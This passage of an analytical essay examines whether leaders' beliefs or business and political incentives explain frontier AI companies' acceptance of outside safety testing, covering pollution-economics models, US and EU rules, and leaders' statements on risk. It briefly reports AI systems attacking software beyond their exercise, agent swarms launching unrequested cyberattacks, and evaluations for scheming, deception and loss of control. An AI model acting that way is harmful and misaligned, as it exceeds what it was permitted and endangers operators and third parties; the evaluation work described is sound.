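If both leaders have in mind a disaster costing $1 trillion, the first expects the test to prevent $1 billion of harm on average, and the second expects it to prevent only $10 million. The first tests and the second doesn't, purely because their beliefs differ. But their hundredfold disagreement about the danger affects the decision only when the harm is between $25 billion and $2.5 trillion. Below that range neither should test, and above it both should.

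The rule also depends on whose harm the leader counts. A leader who counts only the company's losses can't lose more than the company is worth. If the leader also counts harm to the public, a million deaths at $10 million each would put $10 trillion at stake, and even a 0.01% chance of danger would make the test worth $100 million. A leader who doubts the danger but counts public harm may therefore have more reason to test than one who expects danger but considers only shareholders. The rule also assumes that the company will fix whatever the outside testers find. If it would launch anyway half the time, the harm needed to justify the test doubles.

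### Why fear of AI isn't enough

The last row of the table shows a gap in the belief account, because a leader can be very worried about AI and still think outside testing is nearly useless. The leader in that row is a hundred times more worried than the one in the row above but has a hundred times less confidence in outside testers, so the amount of harm needed to justify a test is the same for both.

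Such a leader might trust the company's own tests more. Insiders have the most access and time, and OpenAI's own experts got more alarming results from GPT-6 Astra than Irregular did. But SecureBio caught a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. Two equally frightened leaders could therefore reasonably disagree about how much outside testing adds.

A worried leader may also distrust the testers. The more dangerous the leader thinks the model is, the more harm they would expect if a helpful-only version leaked. Fear therefore makes outside testing seem riskier as well as more valuable.

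The account has the most trouble with leaders who believe that reaching the frontier first is safer. Suppose such a leader thinks a delay for testing would slightly increase, by *r*, the chance that a reckless rival gets there first and causes the same catastrophe. The test then costs $25 million plus an expected loss of *r* times the harm. With a 1% chance of danger and a 10% chance that outsiders catch it, the test lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If *r* is larger than that, the test does more harm than good by the leader's own estimate, and a larger catastrophe strengthens the case against it. A short test may not make a company lose its lead, but a leader who wants to launch quickly has an obvious motive to believe that it would.

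The account therefore also needs leaders to believe that outsiders catch things insiders miss and can be trusted with the model. Some evidence from another field suggests that beliefs of this kind matter. *Sustainability reporting and external assurance* surveyed 105 companies listed in the UK about whether they paid an outsider to check their sustainability reports. Companies were more likely to do so if their decision makers saw benefits in the check, and less likely if they saw high costs. Decision makers saw more benefit when they considered the checker independent. But where institutional investors demanded an outside check, the decision makers' own views seemed to matter less. The survey thus supports the belief account where companies are free to choose, but suggests that leaders' beliefs explain less when someone powerful demands a check.

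### What the belief account predicts

If leaders' beliefs decide which companies accept outside testing, testing should stay fairly stable when politics change. A leader who fears catastrophe has the same reason to test whether or not the government cares about AI safety. Chin and colleagues similarly found that liberal chief executives' support for corporate social responsibility (CSR) depended less than conservatives' on how well the company had recently done. In an extract published by Social Science Space (2013), they called the conservatives "fair weather supporters", who promote CSR when they think they can spare the resources. A company that invites testers while a bill is pending and drops them once the bill fails would look like a fair-weather supporter of testing. However, the effect of even sincere values may depend on politics. *The effects of political orientation on corporate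 social (ir)responsibility* (2019), which covered 751 American chief executives, linked liberal leaders to more responsible conduct overall but qualified the result for years with a Democratic president.

What outsiders test for should also reflect the leader's fears. A company that mainly wants goodwill from a security agency can offer tests of whether its models help with weapons and hacking, which such agencies care about. A company whose leader fears losing control of AI should also want outsiders to look for deception and sabotage. Tests for these are stronger evidence of the leader's influence when the company arranged them itself, because UK AISI also examines loss of control, and a company might get such a test just by cooperating with the British government.

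If leaders' beliefs decide, worried leaders should use private evaluators even when doing so brings no political benefit. METR, one such evaluator, can't award a contract or hold back a regulation. Working with it may still improve a company's reputation, so access alone is weak evidence of sincere concern. Giving an evaluator deep access and enough time for a proper test, and letting it publish an embarrassing result, would be stronger evidence.

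If leaders' beliefs decide, founder-controlled companies should accept either much more or much less outside testing than other companies, for the reason Adams and colleagues give. If their testing instead resembles that of companies with strong boards, and follows the same laws and contracts, the founders' opinions probably have little effect.

Finally, testing should change when the person in charge of releases changes. Timing matters, as it did in Bertrand and Schoar's check, because a new leader can't have caused a change that was already under way. So does the reason for the appointment. If a founder brings in a new head of AI as part of a new strategy, any increase in testing may come from the strategy, and the founder's own views may not have changed. The most informative case would be a leader who left through illness or retirement and was succeeded by someone who saw the danger differently,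 while the company's customers, its rivals and the laws it faced stayed much the same.

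## The case that incentives decide

The incentive account doesn't require a company's leader to be cynical. A chief executive who fears catastrophe and one who dismisses the idea may both invite testers, because refusing would hurt either company more than the test would.

### Heading off a law

Economists worked out the logic of regulatory pre-emption long before frontier AI models existed, mostly by studying pollution. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that firms sometimes cut pollution voluntarily so that the public won't bother to fight for a stricter law.

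They set out the full model, a three-stage game, in a 1998 working paper of the same title. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Next, consumers see the cut and decide whether to campaign for a legal limit. Campaigning is expensive because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby while the firms lobby against them. Finally, firms make and sell their goods under the resulting rules. Consumers will accept a smaller cut than they could win by campaigning, because it spares them the expense. Firms can therefore avoid a legal limit by cutting just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile.

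How much firms do voluntarily depends on how hard it is to organise against them. If it is very hard, nobody will campaign and firms volunteer nothing. As it gets easier, firms have to offer more. If it gets very easy, offering enough to prevent a campaign may cost more than the political fight, so firms may stop volunteering altogether just when a law is most likely.

Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not then restrict. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used each state's per capita membership in two environmental groups to measure the threat of a law. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. This measure is imperfect because the prediction relied partly on how educated and how Republican each state was, and both could affect pollution in other ways, such as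 through the kinds of factory a state attracts.

For AI, the outside test takes the place of the pollution cut, and the people who might press for a law are campaigners, legislators and worried officials. A simple rule is that a company tests if

cost of the test < (fall in the chance of a law) × (cost of that law to the company).

Maxwell and colleagues' model doesn't contain a probability of this kind, so the rule is a simplification. If a law would cost the company $1 billion in delays, paperwork and lost sales, the $25 million test pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the law by more than 2.5 percentage points. That threshold rises to 25 points for a law costing $100 million and falls to a quarter of a point for one costing $10 billion.

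This rule doesn't include the chance that the model is dangerous. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary should therefore be as willing to test as one who is very worried about it, if both expect the same law.

Unlike a pollution cut, which gives the public what it wants, a safety test produces information, and alarming information could make a law more likely. When UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software unrelated to its exercise, it gave supporters of regulation a good argument. A company that tests only to avoid a law would want to announce the test but control which results are published. OpenAI's right to approve what its assessors publish would serve that purpose, though it also protects trade secrets.

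### Why each company would rather its rivals paid

A law would bind every developer, so they all gain when one makes it less likely. Suppose a law would cost each of five companies $1 billion, and each company that runs a $25 million test lowers the chance of the law by one percentage point. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with a world where nobody tests.

| | The other four test | The other four don't |
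|---|---|---|
| This company tests | Gains $25 million | Loses $15 million |
| This company doesn't test | Gains $40 million | No change |

The company is $15 million better off if it doesn't test, whatever its rivals do. Yet all five companies would be better off if everyone tested than if nobody did. Maxwell and colleagues found the same free-rider problem in their model, where firms acting separately can prevent a law in fewer circumstances than firms acting together.

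A joint pledge lets each company sign on condition that its rivals do. This may be why AI developers so often make safety promises in groups, from the seven companies at the White House in 2023 to the six that signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Joint pledging may also explain the promises' loose wording. A company can sign, share the credit and skip the test, because signatures are public but few people can see whether a test took place.

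Some companies have an incentive to test even without a pledge. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a firm will act alone if its own small contribution would prevent the law. The best-known AI developers may be in that position, because legislators think of them first. If a refusal by OpenAI alone would raise the chance of a law by three percentage points, testing is worth $30 million to OpenAI whatever its rivals do. A small developer whose refusal nobody would notice has no such incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore test the most because they are the most visible, rather than because their leaders are the most worried.

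Lyon (2000), one of the three economists, later proposed in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that voluntary agreements between governments and firms may be weak tools that officials use when opposition rules out anything stronger. On this less flattering reading, a company signs because signing requires little of it, and no tougher rule was coming anyway. The recent history of testing in the United States gives some support to both readings.

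### How testing became part of dealing with Washington

President Biden supported safety testing when the US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked an order that had required AI companies to test for safety and share the results. His administration favoured deregulation until 2026, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026). The institute kept testing under its new name, CAISI. It renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, though NIST didn't explain what had changed.

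Neither company withdrew from outside testing in 2025, when a strict federal law looked unlikely. That counts against the idea that they accepted testing only to avoid such a law. They might still have continued because they wanted the new administration's goodwill, which is a different incentive.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. Axios pointed out in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance, which would require companies to get official approval before releasing new models. The companies can't have negotiated their agreements overnight, so the reports didn't prompt them. But firms in regular contact with officials probably knew what was under discussion before the press did.

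xAI's earliest confirmed agreement dates from 5 May 2026. At least one commentator has said that xAI had an earlier one, but no announcement of it has come to light. NIST called all three May agreements new. It also spoke of "expanded industry collaborations", but MeriTalk and Axios both identify the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI may still have had an earlier, unannounced arrangement.

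Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days before wider release, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

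Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". This places the review before even a limited release to selected outsiders, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or pre-clearance. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency are in charge, rather than CAISI, and they consult the Commerce Department.

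The order looks like Lyon's weak tool so far, since industry pressure appears to have helped shrink it before Trump signed it. But within weeks the government showed it could punish a company without a new law. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen security. Gao reported that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a few trusted partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that this was a "soft compliance" system. She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

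If a ban took a new model earning $20 million a day off the market for two weeks, the company would lose $280 million in revenue. A $25 million test would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a ban by about nine percentage points. It is less clear whether outside testing lowers that chance. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI, and both METR and UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, but the government imposed the controls anyway.

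*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House said it had completed the framework for the 30-day reviews by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff from those companies and others, including Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the text at the White House on 4 August, though Forlini reported that it was unclear whether it was final. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites people who said that the framework exempts open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has less to gain in Washington from a test.

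Large companies might even welcome official testing because it burdens smaller ones. Innes and Sam (2008) list raising rivals' costs among the possible motives for voluntary action on pollution. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework and argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers. Smaller laboratories worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Fortune (2026). However, the exemption for open weights reduces the large companies' advantage because it spares some of their cheapest competitors the review.

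### When the White House objected to British testing

In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI did. It explained, "Because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By then Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model to UK AISI, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration dropped its objection in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI launched it in November.

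This episode is some of the best evidence for the incentive account, because Sam Altman ran OpenAI and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic throughout, and their opinions about catastrophe are unlikely to have changed and changed back within two months. The White House's request may also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, although the press reported the request only after the model's release, and Anthropic had separately paused some outside cyber evaluations. The episode shows less about why the companies had originally invited UK AISI.

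### Whether testing wins contracts

If companies accept testing to win government work, they should sign testing agreements before they get contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with the testing institute almost a year earlier, but Google and xAI were chosen nearly ten months before they signed with CAISI. Microsoft also signed with CAISI in May 2026, though it was not one of the four.

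The Pentagon therefore did not require a CAISI agreement for that work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticised the Pentagon's projects for going ahead without the independent assessment that military systems have traditionally needed. If the buyer doesn't insist on testing, the prospect of a sale gives a company little reason to accept it.

Companies may still use testing to protect work they already have. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were suggesting ways to keep federal contracts flowing in August 2026. Private customers may also care whether a company accepts testing. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were a form of "political insurance" for corporate technology buyers, because a business that wants federal contracts takes a risk if its AI supplier is out of favour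 with the government.

Anthropic's experience suggests that working with CAISI does not reliably protect a company from government penalties. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 despite this work, and federal judges backed the decision the next month. Patience concluded that the government can still penalize a supplier whose ethics conflict with its security aims.

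### What the law requires

Governments could simply require outside testing, which would make leaders' beliefs largely irrelevant. The laws in force so far require little of it.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. A company that signs the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promises to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models in addition to the company's own tests. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

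OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers outside testing, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is a poor guide to whether a company uses outside testers, though, since Meta has used them and Mistral is not known to have done so before a launch. Signatories send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have used outside testers without the public knowing.

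California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not testing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still weaken both laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

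| Rule | What it asks about outside testing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions | In effect; the EU can enforce the underlying AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory outside test | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
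| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access | Signed; framework complete but unpublished |

The EU's maximum fine for a large developer is far higher than California's. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and has had this power since 2 August 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, so a $25 million test is worth the money if it lowers the chance of that fine by more than 8.3 percentage points. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation. Avoiding a fine of that size wouldn't justify the test even if the fine were certain, and a company can avoid it by disclosure alone.

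Companies may also accept outside testing to protect themselves in court. Innes and Sam list avoiding future liability as a motive for cutting pollution voluntarily. If a model helped someone commit a serious crime, the developer could point to an outside test as evidence that it had taken care. But if the test had warned of the danger and the developer had launched the model anyway, the test would help the victims' case. Fear of lawsuits therefore encourages testing only when a company expects good results or is willing to fix what testers find.

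### What the incentive account predicts

Once a company has acted, people can easily find an incentive to explain what it did. If xAI signs with CAISI, they can say it wants contracts or, if it already has them, that it wants to keep them. If the Pentagon turns on a company that cooperated, they can say the company was trying to impress its private customers. An explanation that can fit any outcome can't be tested, so anyone who argues that incentives decide must state their predictions before looking at the cases.

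1. Testing should increase when a law looks likely and decrease when the threat recedes. Once a law is certain, a test can no longer prevent it, and companies should do what the law requires and little more.
2. Companies should prefer government testers to private ones, because only a government can change a rule or take a model off the market. If two governments disagree, a company should side with the one that can help or hurt it more.
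3. Companies should arrange tests for misuse and security, the main concerns of American officials, before tests for loss of control. The June order covers only hacking ability.

The prediction about timing should count only bills that would bind the company and require more than it already does, because some legislature is nearly always considering an AI bill. The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic fit this narrower prediction. The US AI Safety Institute announced them in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits but was vetoed by the governor a month later. However, both companies had already promised outside testing in 2023, so the bill may have affected the timing of the agreements more than the decision to accept testing.

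OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of private evaluators is harder to explain by incentives. Apollo's tests for scheming and METR's for automated AI research both fall outside the June order. A defender of the incentive account could reply that a good report from METR reassures customers and investors. That reply would be fair if companies with more to gain from such reassurance also used private evaluators more. Otherwise, it just adds an incentive after the fact to fit what the companies did.

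## What leaders say about risk, and whether they mean it

Comparing the two accounts requires measuring leaders' beliefs independently of how much their companies test. If inviting outside testers counted as a sign of worry, every company that invited them would have a worried leader by definition, and the belief account could never be shown wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. That promise is itself a form of outside testing, so it can't also be used as evidence of the belief that is supposed to explain testing.

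### Two documents from 2023

The most quoted evidence of what AI leaders believe is a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatures (IT Brew, 2023). The signatories listed on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI work, signed as head of the start-up Inflection AI.

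Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Arthur Mensch of Mistral did not sign. CIO Dive noted at the time that no one from Amazon did either. A missing signature is weak evidence of a leader's views. Pichai, Nadella and Huang ran publicly traded companies, where a chief executive who signs a warning about extinction may have to explain it to shareholders. Some of their senior colleagues did sign, including Google's James Manyika and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

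Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month moratorium on developing advanced AI systems. It had more than 1,100 signatories, according to Kahn (2023), including Musk, who launched xAI less than four months later. None of the leaders in the table below signed it. The heads of the three best-known laboratories therefore endorsed a one-sentence statement that asked nothing of them, but not a letter that asked them to pause development. Amodei gave a reason in September 2026, writing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave.

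### Coding the leaders

In the coding below, "concerned" leaders have treated catastrophe as a serious possibility both before 2025 and since. "Mixed" leaders acknowledge the danger but play it down, or send conflicting signals about how much it should matter. "Dismissive" leaders reject the fear or complain about it. Leaders who have made no clear statement get no code, because their silence could reflect any view.

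Amodei has the longest record of public statements on risk. He told an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, but also described the world as "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September 2026 he was warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build it. His 25% is therefore best read as a guess about people's behaviour as well as the technology.

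Hassabis declined to put a number on the chance of catastrophe when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in July 2025, but said it was not zero and probably not negligible. He also agreed with Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Suleyman, in a November 2025 essay for Microsoft, asked how anyone would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people.

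Pichai is harder to classify. On the same podcast in June 2025, he called the underlying risk "pretty high" but was optimistic that humanity would rise to meet it. Mensch told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence and that talk of it was about "creating God". Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. In January 2026 he complained that talk of the end of the world was scaring off investment, including investment that would make AI safer.

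| Leader | Before 2025 | 2025–2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Researched AI risk in 2016; signed the 2023 statement | Called for a slowdown; delayed training a model | Concerned |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the statement | Called the risk non-negligible; backed a slowdown | Concerned |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Signed the statement | Asked how anyone would contain superhuman AI | Concerned |
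| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Wrote of AI as a threat to human existence in 2015; signed the statement; asked for licensing | Opposed compulsory vetting in 2025; backed a slowdown in 2026 | Mixed |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Did not sign | Called the risk high but was optimistic | Mixed |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Did not sign | Complained about talk of doom | Dismissive |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Did not sign; rejected the idea of artificial general intelligence | Not established | Dismissive, on older evidence |
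| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Did not sign | Not established | None |
| Amazon's leadership | Nobody signed | Not established | None |

On the same scale, Musk would count as concerned and LeCun as dismissive. The codes describe what these people have said in public, and there are good reasons to doubt that they believe it.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. The 2023 statement is a good example, because an executive who wasn't worried about risk might sign it to look responsible, just as a worried one would sign it out of concern.

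Suppose half of all AI executives are sincerely worried, and that 90% of the worried ones and 60% of the others would sign a statement about AI risk. A signature then raises the chance that the signer is worried from 50% to only 60%. Suppose also that 40% of the worried and 5% of the others would make a particular sacrifice. An executive who makes it has an 89% chance of being worried. One who doesn't still has a 39% chance, because most worried executives wouldn't make it either. These numbers are invented, but in practice too, a sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of concern than its absence is of unconcern.

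Warnings can even be good for business, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Trent, a blogger, argued that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "It is called 'existential risk.'" A slowdown would also benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down.

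Altman and Musk also responded favourably to the September essay, even though Altman's company was, by Karpf's account, losing to Anthropic. This counts against the suspicion that a slowdown would mainly protect the leader, since its rivals should then have objected. But endorsing a slowdown that nobody has yet agreed on doesn't commit them to anything either.

### Convenient beliefs

A leader can sincerely believe something because it is convenient. Amodei argues that if Anthropic didn't build powerful AI, authoritarian states might get there first. He also believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one company's careful practices put pressure on others to copy them, and he says this works better if that company is in the lead. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. His argument may well be right, but it is also very convenient for the head of a leading AI company.

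The convenient part of Amodei's view is the step from "this is dangerous" to "so my company should build it". The fear on its own might have led him to quit. Coding him as "concerned" records the fear but leaves out that step, which may matter more for what the company does.

Leaders who say they are less worried deserve just as much doubt, though sceptics of Amodei's warnings often forget this. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train large models, so Huang would lose sales in a slowdown. Mensch's company has been trying to catch up with richer American ones, and strict rules justified by distant dangers might make that harder.

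### Worried founders and the companies they start

Even if Amodei means every word and Anthropic tests more than most companies, that wouldn't show that his present opinions cause the testing. Amodei says his view of AI risk led to the founding of Anthropic. A company founded for that reason writes safety into its policies, leads its customers to expect it, and attracts worried staff. According to Trent, for example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, has put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10%.

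Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A reputation for safety therefore helps Anthropic hire, so the company would still have strong reasons to keep testing even if Amodei became convinced that AI was harmless.

The founder's original worry would then be a common cause of both his later statements and the company's testing. The belief account could still be right, but it would apply to the beliefs founders held when they set up their companies. This weakens the prediction that testing should change when a leader's mind changes. Leaders who took over or joined an existing company provide better evidence. Suleyman brought his worries to Microsoft, which he hadn't founded and whose habits he hadn't set, so a change in how Microsoft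 tests its own models after his arrival would be better evidence about the effect of belief than anything at Anthropic.

### Altman's two Senate hearings

Altman's testimony is the clearest case of a leader's statements changing with circumstances. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that "we cause significant harm to the world", according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reports that when asked what he would do about it, he first proposed a new federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence.

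Two years later, Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). When a senator asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes.

By the second hearing, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened with an attack on European-style rules. OpenAI had also grown. Altman told the senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that the company was building data centres under a $500 billion project, so any delay would have cost it far more than in 2023. The forecaster Peter Wildeford compared the two appearances in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at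 the Senate AI Hearing*. One guess in that post is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Gary Marcus, who had testified next to Altman in 2023, was harsher, accusing him of an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*.

Altman changed his mind about a licensing agency even though AI models had become more capable since he proposed it. He had offered the agency as his first answer to the danger, and if he had proposed it out of fear, it should have become more attractive to him. His defenders can say that he changed his mind about the policy but not about the danger. Plenty of people fear AI and also think a licensing agency would be slow or clumsy, and he did tell the 2025 hearing that there would need to be "some guardrails".

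In September 2026 Altman changed position again and supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The US government had also turned back towards safety by then, so each of his three positions suited the politics of its date. But he may also have been alarmed by a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's own agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His public positions are therefore a poor guide to how worried he is at any given time, so he counts as mixed even though he signed the 2023 statement.

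### When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's case is harder for the belief account to explain, because the company dropped a demanding commitment while its leader's stated fear was growing. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. A month earlier, Amodei had written that real danger was closer than in 2023.

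Anthropic (2026) published its reasons for rewriting the policy. It had hoped that clear thresholds would show everyone when a model had become dangerous, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low, yet those tests didn't prove it was high. Federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might also be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". The company said it could have kept its promise on paper by defining the future safeguards loosely, but preferred to rewrite the policy openly. The new version includes non-binding public goals and regular risk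 reports.

One executive told *Time*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Hassabis had recently made a similar point about slowing down alone.

A frightened leader could sincerely accept the point about competitors. The argument that the thresholds are blurry is less convincing, because someone who can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to slow down or stop. Anthropic replies that it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, and that the uncertainty mainly weakened its case for getting others to act. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was unpersuaded and wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Whoever is right, Amodei's stated concern did not stop Anthropic from dropping the promise once it expected to lose a lot by keeping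 it.

### A delay that cost something

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The delay was a small-scale version of what the company's executive had said made no sense. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

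He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half that lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

This is much better evidence of sincerity than a signature, but outsiders can't check whether training would really have started in November, and Anthropic still had its new 5.2 models to sell. A company preparing to sell shares might also accept a six-week pause to gain a reputation as the responsible choice. Six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required. Amodei says he would stop altogether if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but nobody can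 test that promise unless he changes his mind.

### What leaders wrote before they had companies to protect

Early writings avoid some of these problems because the leaders had less to gain when they wrote them. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but assume it was far off. At the time, he had no AI model to advertise or regulator to win over. Amodei was researching AI's risks by 2016, about five years before Anthropic was founded. Both men probably believed in the danger before it was useful to say so.

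Private messages can reveal more than public statements, and some came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that almost certainly no one could. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, someone other than Google should do it first. The email contains both the fear of AI and the convenient conclusion, and Altman wrote it months before OpenAI existed to benefit from either.

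Altman's email was private, but he was trying to interest a rich man who was known to fear AI, so he had good reason to sound worried too. The blog post is better evidence on this point because he published it for anyone to read. But it dates from 2015, so it can't show whether he was still as frightened ten years later, when he told the Senate that vetting would be disastrous.

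## Meta before and after its change of AI leadership

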